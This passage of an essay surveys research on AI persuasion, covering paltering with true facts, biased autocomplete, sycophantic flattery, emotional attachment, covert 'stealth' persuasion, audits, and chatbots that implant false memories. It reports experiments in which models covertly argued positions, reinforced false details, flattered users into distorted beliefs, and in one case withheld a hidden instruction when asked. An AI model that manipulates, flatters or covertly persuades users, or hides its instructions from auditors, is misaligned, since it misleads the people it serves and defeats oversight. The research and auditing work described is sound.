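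In the first experiment, the corrections reduced belief by 19.2 points, which left people about six points less convinced of the theory than before they had heard any argument for it. However, the corrections came immediately, and the researchers first told people that the AI had misled them, which nobody would tell them if a chatbot deceived them at home.

The accuracy instruction in the table's third row told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and it cut the promoting effect by about two-thirds. Belief in the theory rose by 8% of its starting level when the AI argued for it, and fell by 21% when the AI argued against it. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it made no attempt to do so, often because it had started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points.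 In the rest, the model argued for the theory and raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's effect. So of the roughly seven points that the instruction removed from the promoting effect, about four came from weaker arguments and three from the conversations in which the model did not promote the theory.

GPT-5.2, one of the four frontier models in the fourth experiment, went further without any such instruction. The researchers had told all four models they could invent evidence, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote and lowered belief in them by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable system that behaves this way, though most hadn't by the start of 2026.

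### When every reason is true

With the accuracy instruction, few of the model's claims were false, but the promoting conversations still raised belief by several points. Costello and colleagues attribute this partly to paltering. A model can stress the suspicious facts, leave out the context that explains them, and place two true statements side by side so that the reader infers a third that is false. Belief rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations with standard GPT-4o. As with the missing maintenance cost, checking each claim separately doesn't reveal the problem.

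In these cases the conclusion was usually false. Philosophers have also asked whether it is wrong to select true evidence for a true conclusion. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions. The persuader wants someone to believe a claim and thinks the claim is true and well supported. The persuader also knows a fact that the listener might count as strong evidence against the claim, and omits it for fear that it would mislead them. Finally, the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

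Suppose the barrier will pay for itself, with every cost included. The system also has a report that a barrier in the next town ran far over budget because the builder went bankrupt. It classes the report as irrelevant, predicts that it would put the resident off, and doesn't mention it. She reaches a true conclusion by sound reasoning from true premises. Attributing aims and beliefs to an AI system is controversial, but its developers could certainly have the aims that Breakey describes.

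Breakey thinks this wrongs her in three ways. She didn't consent to it, since people who argue for something usually present their case as complete, and the method would stop working if the persuader announced it. It disrespects her as a thinker, because someone else has secretly decided which facts she can handle. It also makes her later decisions less her own, because she bases them on evidence someone arranged to produce them. The method has a practical drawback too, because she will have no answer when a neighbour tells her about the next town's barrier, and she may reasonably wonder what else the system left out.

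Breakey argues that she had no reason to think she was hearing only one side, in response to the objection that she is an adult and could have looked for other sources. Breakey also considers the objection that true beliefs matter, sometimes a great deal, and allows that an emergency might justify the practice. But Breakey points out that good consequences don't ordinarily entitle us to override people's consent, and that persuaders tend to overestimate how likely they are to be right.

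In several settings, though, people may leave out contrary evidence:

- A lawyer or a salesperson may present one side, because everyone knows that this is their job.
- A speaker with ten minutes may use them on the points that matter most.
- A teacher may keep a confusing fact from young children, whose autonomy is still developing and who can judge the choice for themselves later.

Stephen John argues that scientists should be willing to hide some of their ordinary methods. Laypeople have an idealised picture of how science works, John says, so if climate scientists are open about those methods, people may wrongly stop believing in global warming. Breakey rejects this because it would have a whole profession secretly managing what the public believes.

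An AI system that writes a one-sided case at the user's request is in the lawyer's position, but one that answers a question is not, unless it says it is arguing one side. Shopping assistants are harder to classify. Breakey gives the ambiguous case of a friend who sells cars. A buyer might expect more frankness from the friend than from a stranger who sells cars, and a chatbot with a friendly manner and a product to sell could create the same confusion. Limited time is a weak excuse for a system that can write 294 words in under a second. The reader's limited attention could still be a reason to leave facts out, but the system could mention the bankrupt builder in one sentence and say why it thinks the fact doesn't matter.

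In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall argues that persuasion can be disrespectful even when the persuader leaves nothing out. People often hold political beliefs partly for personal reasons, such as staying close to their family or community, while taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. A persuader who ignores those reasons is insensitive, and one who brings them up is rude. One who silently works around them, for instance by choosing examples that won't threaten the listener's friendships, treats them as something to manipulate. Marshall thinks persuasion is often justified anyway, and that fully informed consent can remove the disrespect. This gives AI systems a reason not to start political arguments unprompted, but it doesn't count against giving users the arguments they request.

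### Could an AI convince anyone of anything?

In the comments on *Hacking humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked when it is bad for an AI to change people's minds, given that universities do so too. Stuart Armstrong (2017) replied with a test for any condition meant to keep an AI's influence within bounds. If an AI that obeyed the condition could still convince any human of any belief, then the condition doesn't limit the AI's power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth.

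Armstrong had noted in the same thread that people partly judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. Most of us accept a quiet twenty-minute chat but consider it brainwashing to repeat a message for weeks to someone who isn't allowed to sleep. An AI might achieve the results of brainwashing through a quiet chat alone.

For the artifact norm, C is the rule that the system may influence people only with things they can examine, cite and reject. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this rule could fail. Suppose there are 20 true, independent facts about the barrier. Twelve suggest that it will pay for itself and eight suggest that it won't, and each should double a reader's odds in the direction it points. A reader who starts undecided and sees all 20 should end up at 2¹² ÷ 2⁸, or 16 to 1 in favour. A document that lists only the eight contrary facts would take the same reader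 to 2⁸, or 256 to 1 against. Every line would have a genuine source, as in the spreadsheet with the missing study.

When a question like this has plenty of evidence on both sides, a system could lead a careful reader to either conclusion without breaking the norm. The norm therefore fails Armstrong's test here unless it also covers omissions. It does better when nearly all the evidence is on one side, since no selection of true facts will show that seven is an even number. A reader is also safer if she knows that the list is one-sided, because she learns only that at least eight contrary facts exist, and there could still be twelve on the other side.

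Real people are much harder to persuade than the reader in this model, and no system that researchers have tested comes close to persuading every person of every claim. The most persuasive combination of methods in the 2025 project had an estimated effect of about 16 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that some people stayed anchored to their first opinions even after repeated exposure to an AI's arguments. Those who changed their minds more tended to trust language models more, and trust in AI was also among the strongest predictors of belief change in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

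An AI also has to get people to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world, where people aren't paid to listen to political arguments. Simon also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments imply. Their point applies best to unwanted messages from strangers, and less to the resident, who started the conversation about the barrier herself.

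None of this shows that the norm is strong enough, because Armstrong added that the test can only show that a condition is too weak. A condition fails if it lets an AI convince everyone of everything, but one that prevents this may still be too weak. A system that could shift opinion by only two or three points could still decide a close vote on the barrier.

Restricting AI systems to documents would reduce their influence somewhat. In the 2025 project, people who held a conversation with an AI moved 41% to 52% further than people who read a 200-word message from the same model. But the restriction would weaken good arguments along with bad ones. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied people with conspiratorial beliefs in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the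 killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an irrelevant chat, a conversation with an AI lowered belief in the theory by about seven points in both cases. A static list of the known facts lowered it by about one. The list didn't address anyone's particular theory, so a document written for the individual might have done better. Still, a defender of the strict version has to accept that some people would go on believing falsehoods that a conversation would have corrected.

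### An opponent or a second summary

An obvious remedy for one side choosing the evidence is to let the other side choose some too. In the model above, an advocate for the barrier would present the 12 facts in its favour, an opponent would present the eight against it, and the reader would arrive at the correct odds of 16 to 1. She wouldn't have to guess what the advocate left out, because the opponent would have a strong incentive to tell her.

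Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this idea to supervise advanced AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of the proposal in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so some of the evidence was inspectable. The story also contained the answer, whereas no text yet records how often the river will flood in 2050.

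Debate can mislead when the two sides get equal space but one has a stronger case. If the advocates for and against the barrier each have room for only eight facts, the reader sees eight on each side and concludes that the odds are even. An independent summary of all 20 facts would avoid this, but the reader would have to trust whoever wrote it.

The opponent also has to put up real resistance. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) added a second AI agent to a conversation for the first to persuade. People found the persuading agent more convincing when the second agent gave in than when it resisted, although neither version differed reliably from the control condition. A company that supplied both the advocate and a weak opponent might therefore make its advocate more persuasive than it would be with no opponent.

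The corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments are the closest test of how a second conversation affects beliefs that people held beforehand. They reversed the effect of the arguments for conspiracy theories. In the fourth experiment, they also preserved the effect of the arguments against conspiracy theories, so the second conversation didn't simply push people away from whatever they had just heard. But it was meant to correct false claims, which was possible only because the researchers knew which side had misled people. It was more like honest fact-checking than opposing advocacy, so it could have missed paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

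People would probably need this help every time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations build no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. MIT Sloan's article recommends that companies check an AI's output outside the original chat and have separate AI systems judge it. The resident can do something similar for free by asking a different company's assistant for the strongest case against the barrier. If the reply mentions an upkeep cost or a bankrupt builder, she can ask the first system why it left that out.

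## Influence that is not presented as argument

The resident can ask for the case against the barrier because she knows the system has argued for it. She gets no such cue when the system influences her through help with a letter, a choice of examples, a compliment or friendly company. She may then come to believe something that nobody presented to her as a claim. One form of this is stealth persuasion, in which a system argues for a position during conversations about something else, without saying that it is trying to persuade.

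### Words in the user's own text

Many writing assistants suggest the rest of a sentence in grey text, which the user can accept by pressing a key. In an early test, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people replied to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant's side affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

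Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. *Science Advances* published the experiments in March 2026, and Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions favouring testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

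The suggestions contained reasons. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The participant could reject the suggestion by typing something else, but the reason came without a source or an opposing consideration. It was also phrased as the participant's own opinion, so there was no other speaker to question.

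A third group in the first experiment read the AI's arguments as a list before they started writing, and their opinions moved less. Since the arguments were the same, the difference must come from how people encountered them. This is some evidence of bypassing, though suggestions that appear at every pause may also just get more attention than a list. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or simply have one side's arguments fresh in mind, and the arguments themselves play much of a role only in the last case.

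The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning some participants about the bias in advance did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others immediately afterwards.

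Warnings seem to work better in conversation. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who were warned that a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations for the stronger of two warnings. Perhaps people can discount what a chatbot tells them more easily than sentences that feel like their own writing.

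The ability to edit is a weak safeguard if users seldom use it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraphs until they reflected their opinions, but participants changed only 23% of them, mostly in minor ways. Many may have been happy with the text, but others may not have read it closely. One participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), an interview study, read every suggestion in full until the fourth sentence, then "kinda started believing in it" and began accepting suggestions without reading to the end.

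The resident who checked her letter only for tone was therefore behaving quite normally.

### Framing and the choice of examples

An assistant can also shape a belief by choosing which considerations to raise. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested one chatbot that favoured higher defence spending and one that favoured lower, and hid this aim from participants. Political moderates were more likely to lower their preferred budget when the chatbot emphasised domestic uses for the money. Talk of economic stability and national strength moved people towards higher budgets. However, some people whose values clashed with the message moved away from it.

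The participants saw a discussion of relevant points and came away with a different sense of what the decision depended on. They did not have a list of the points the chatbot could have raised instead.

This can happen even when the system isn't promoting a view of its own. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study what happens when a system picks examples that fit what the user already thinks. Suppose the resident suspects that most flood barriers pay for themselves, and asks for examples. She thinks the true share is either 80% or 50%. If the system picked towns at random, each success would favour the higher figure by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Five successes would favour it by 1.6⁵, or about 10 to 1, so if she started out thinking the two equally likely, she should end up 91% sure of the higher figure. But a system that looks for agreeable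 examples would have found five successes whichever figure was true, so they should not change her mind.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let *p*(*h*) be the probability that users give to a hypothesis *h*, and suppose that the share of users who propose *h* to the system matches it. The system then gives each user an example *d* drawn as if that user's hypothesis were true. Across all users, examples appear with frequency *p*(*d*), the sum of *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) over every hypothesis. Each user applies Bayes' rule and arrives at *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*d*). Averaging this over all the examples cancels *p*(*d*):

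Σ *p*(*d*) × [*p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*d*)] = *p*(*h*)

The average belief does not change, so users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each user who keeps asking grows more certain of their first guess. Their only mistake in reasoning is to assume that the examples are a fair sample.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". After each guess, the AI showed another set that fitted the rule.

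| How the AI chose the next set | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, with an instruction to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no special instruction | 5.9% |

An ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1, did no better than one the researchers had told to confirm every guess, and it raised participants' confidence by a similar amount. Every example was true, so participants needed to know how the AI had picked them. The game took about five minutes, so it shows how the process starts but little about what happens later.

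### Agreement and flattery

Suppose the resident calls a councillor a liar at a public meeting, then asks the system whether she went too far. It replies that she was standing up for her town. She takes this as sympathy and becomes more certain that she was right. The reply leaves out the councillor's side and makes no claim that she could check.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such replies are and how they affect people. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On forum posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right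 than the other participants did, and were 10% less willing to make amends. Their messages to the other person in the conflict contained an apology or admission of fault 50% of the time, compared with 75% for the other participants.

People rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only echoing them. In another of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People thought less of the advice when told it came from an AI, but it affected their judgment just as much.

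These experiments compared an approving chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot lowering people's confidence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. In a test with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not lead them to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less.

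Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found weaker effects. They had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from blunt to fawning. The version did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions, although about 50 people per version is too few to detect a small effect. People who talked to the blunt version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the unmodified one. They also found the blunt version less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy, although it was the most accurate of the four in a separate test where users pushed them towards wrong answers.

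Flattery may therefore work mostly by leaving out doubts that a franker assistant would have raised. If so, it entrenches beliefs people already hold, and no version of the norm handles that well.

In rare cases the consequences are serious. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated 0.076% as severe in their potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The most common mechanism was flattery, and outright fabrication was rare. Users brought a suspicion, such as that relatives were spying on them, and the assistant answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Users then built on the answer and returned for more confirmation.

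In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people often don't report back. The study didn't randomly assign users to a flattering assistant, so some might have reached the same beliefs without one. Most of these users expressed no regret. Regret was more common among people who had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, and who later said things like "it wasn't me".

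Users gave higher approval ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion, so developers who train models on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, describes some people who realised that the chatbot's praise was flattery and began to doubt their own work. Others valued the validation and credited it with helping their mental health.

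### Emotional attachment

Attachment is even further from argument, because it can change whom a person listens to even when no particular claim is discussed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to befriend people. The friendlier versions joked, confided in users and claimed to have had experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version about either personal matters or public policy every weekday for four weeks.

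People who talked to a friendlier version of the AI felt better understood, by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and sadder when the conversations ended, by six points. They also relied on it more, by 2.7 points, but did not find it more helpful. If reliance rises when perceived helpfulness doesn't, something else is driving the increase. The effect was small, though, and the reliance measure included wanting to discuss problems with the AI as well as acting on its advice.

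Participants' beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious also shifted over the four weeks, although this was not an assigned topic. A friendly manner is poor evidence of consciousness, because the researchers could increase or decrease it.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people were assigned a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. By the end, those with the flattering one were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. This willingness seemed to come from feeling understood, since they were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral chatbot. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles unlabeled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one more often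 praised its objectivity.

If the resident takes her next question about the barrier to a chatbot because she feels understood by it, that feeling gives her no track record to inspect or claim to reject. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, signs of actual harm were more common where users were strongly attached to the assistant or treated it as an authority. But people already in difficulty may be more likely to become attached. The evidence that attachment changes particular beliefs is indirect and weaker than the evidence on writing assistants.

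### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were so blunt that people noticed them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether subtler persuasion would work on people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

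They built an assistant with web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For eight weeks, 1,422 used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The assistant could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view.

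| | Stealth persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rated as trying to persuade, relative to the control group | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
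| Rated as biased, relative to the control group | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The stealth effect on attitudes was just large enough to be statistically significant. The one-point shift in the vote was not.

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered basic income in their conversations, so the researchers gave everyone an economics story in their daily digest and some suggested questions about money. Even then, 40% finished without any mention of basic income. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations.

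Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 SD effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the argument reached, a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

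Users rated the stealth assistant as more biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. Velez and colleagues argue that this makes covert persuasion commercially risky, but the risk looks modest because people in the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

### Openness, dose and opportunity

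People recognised that the overt chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still moved them ten times as far as the stealth one, so openness evidently didn't keep the effect small. Openness may have reduced the effect somewhat, but there is no way to tell because nobody received the same 212-word argument without realising its purpose.

These results don't show that hidden influence is weaker word for word. A typical stealth conversation contained a quarter as many words on the subject, and the researchers measured the overt effect immediately, whereas the stealth argument might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey and whom the argument reached, the estimated effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect with a quarter of the words. The hidden argument could even have been more persuasive per word. But the researchers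 chose this comparison after seeing the data, people with a recent opening may differ from the rest, and the effect may not grow in proportion to the number of words.

Other results suggest that opportunity matters more than secrecy. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a similar instruction to present social media favourably to some of them. Compared with a balanced discussion, the favourable one shifted opinion by 0.17 SD, five times the later stealth effect, and 0.10 SD remained after three weeks. The biased writing assistants moved people by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as far as the overt conversation did. In both cases the researchers had chosen the topic and made sure people spent time on it.

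Velez and colleagues' main point is this gap between the laboratory and everyday use. Survey experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation begins, but such conversations are rare. On their platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. These figures support Tadepalli's and Simon's doubts about how much AI persuasion happens outside experiments. The point also applies to writing assistants, because most people write emails more often than essays on issues like the death penalty.

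Velez and colleagues also describe limits that could make their study overstate or understate persuasion in ordinary use. They studied one issue, chosen because few people have firm views on it and it comes up in everyday talk about work and money, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. For both reasons, ordinary use might produce even less persuasion. On the other hand, their instruction to the models was deliberately restrained, and they did not use the special training that Hackenburg and colleagues found could make models considerably more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive content. A company with fewer scruples could do more, and even a small effect could matter in a close election. Naaman told Science News that flipping one might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania.

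### Why audits can find it

Hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, which anyone can collect. A remark about the barrier may look natural to the resident, who sees only one conversation. But an auditor can send the same hundred questions to a chatbot before and after an update, or to several companies' chatbots, and compare the answers.

Even a restrained instruction leaves traces. If a chatbot raises basic income in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, the chance that it comes up at least once in 100 of them is

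1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

One mention proves little, because an unmodified chatbot will sometimes bring up basic income too. The auditor has to show that the topic comes up more often than it should, or that the remarks lean one way. Asking the chatbot about its instructions is less reliable, since one of the two models Velez and colleagues tested did not reveal the instruction when asked.

Similar comparisons can expose the other routes of influence. To measure flattery, Naveed and Fain gave models pairs of stories describing the same quarrel from opposite sides and counted how often a model told both parties they were in the right. An auditor could test a writing assistant by starting the same sentence many times and counting how often the suggestions favor each side. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on a ten-point scale for friendship-seeking behavior toward users, and scores rose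 by about one point a year between 2023 and 2025.

These methods don't require that anyone intended the influence. He, Qiu and colleagues argue in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (2025) that hidden influence can arise from how developers build AI systems. If a bias came from training, there would be no secret instruction to leak, but the bias would still show in the answers.

Personalisation makes auditing harder. The stealth assistant argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so an auditor who averaged all its answers might see little lean. An auditor using a new account might miss influence aimed at particular people. To catch it, the auditor would need accounts with different histories and opinions, including one that resembles the resident's.

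## Memory editing and implanted beliefs

Unlike hidden persuasion, an implanted memory would leave no text for auditors to collect. Giving the resident a memory of an engineer's report that she never read would change her belief without giving her anything to judge, so it is the most extreme case for the norm.

Nobody can yet edit a person's memories or beliefs directly. But neuroscientists have done something similar in mice, and experimenters have changed what people remember using only a chatbot or an edited photograph.

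### Changing a memory in the brain

Long-term memories are less fixed than they feel. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. A day later they played the tone again, then injected the rats' amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. When they next played the tone, the rats showed much less fear. Rats that received the drug without first hearing the tone again stayed afraid. Recalling the memory apparently made it changeable for a while, and the brain needed new proteins to store it again.

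Neuroscientists call this process reconsolidation. According to *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation*, they have observed it in several species, including humans, and a recalled memory can be updated, strengthened or blocked. Drug studies in people have mostly used propranolol, a heart medicine that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline.

In 2009, Merel Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet gave volunteers small electric shocks while showing them a picture of a spider. The next day the volunteers took propranolol and saw the picture again. A day after that, the drug had removed their fear of the picture, which no longer made them startle more than usual, but they still believed a shock would come when they saw it.

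Other researchers have struggled to repeat such results. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) describes a failed replication from Kindt's own laboratory. Earlier work there had suggested that a memory becomes changeable if something mildly surprising happens while the person recalls it. This time the surprise made no detectable difference, though the researchers say the result is hard to interpret.

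Trials with patients have also had mixed results. In an early study by Alain Brunet and colleagues, people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) recalled their trauma and then took propranolol or a placebo. A week later, those who had taken propranolol reacted less strongly to a description of the event, as measured by heart rate and sweating. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* describes a trial in Nepal in which patients improved about as well on six weekly sessions of propranolol and recall as on the antidepressant paroxetine. But the trial had no placebo group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from propranolol. *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* found no significant difference between propranolol and a placebo in people with a severe fear of dentists. It adds that in some PTSD studies, going over a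 written account of the trauma reduced symptoms whichever pill people took.

Adding a memory is harder than weakening one. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues engineered mice so that the neurons active while a mouse explored a harmless box would afterwards respond to light. The next day they shocked each mouse in a second box while shining light into its brain to reactivate those neurons. When the mouse returned to the first box, it froze in fear, although it had never received a shock there. It did not freeze in an unfamiliar third box.

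The researchers linked two things the mouse had experienced, a box and a shock, rather than writing new content into its brain. The method also required altered genes, a virus injected into the brain and an implanted optical fibre.

As of 2026, the closest experiments in humans have weakened or strengthened existing memories. In 2014, Marijn Kroes and colleagues showed two upsetting picture stories to patients with severe depression. A week later, they reminded the patients of one story just before electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain under anaesthetic. The next day, the patients remembered that story less well than the other one. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues used electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients to replay firing patterns linked to successful remembering, and the patients' memory for pictures improved by about a third. To implant the engineer's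 report, a surgeon would presumably need to know how the resident's neurons represent engineers, barriers and money, and nobody knows how to read those representations from a brain or write them into one.

### False memories from chatbots and edited pictures

The resident might still come to remember a report she never read, because words and pictures can alter memories too. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car accident at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. People who later received misleading information about the sign did worse on a memory test. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

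In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots strengthen the false memories that misleading questions can create. Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. A quarter of them then took a memory test without being questioned. The rest first answered 25 questions, five of which assumed something false. For example, one asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. Some people answered on a form, some answered a scripted chatbot, and some answered a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on their answers. If they accepted a false detail, the GPT-4 chatbot told them they were right and explained why the detail mattered.

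| Questioning | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Participants questioned by the GPT-4 chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as those who were not questioned. The gap shrank from 1.28 to 0.82 false memories within a week because the unquestioned group was making more mistakes by then. The researchers had told the chatbot to reinforce false answers, so the experiment shows what a misleading interviewer can do, not how an ordinary assistant behaves. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

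Pictures have a similar effect. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, had 200 people look through 24 photographs, play Pac-Man for two minutes and then view a second set. For some groups, the researchers had used AI to alter 12 of the photographs in the second set, for instance by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. People who saw the original photographs twice had an average of 2.3 false memories out of 12. Those who saw the altered photographs had 3.8, and those who saw short videos made from the altered photographs had 4.6. The researchers labelled the second set "AI-enhanced", which evidently did not prevent the errors, though there was no unlabelled group to show whether it reduced them.

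A misleading conversation may distort memory more than a misleading text does. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which discussing an article with a misleading chatbot produced more false recollections than reading a misleading summary of it. But PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out that the researchers tested participants' memories immediately and used an article that had no personal importance to the participants.

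People now use AI to summarise meetings they attended, and some American police officers use it to draft reports from their body camera recordings. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied what happens when such a summary is wrong. They first asked ChatGPT and Gemini to describe two 25-second animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision.

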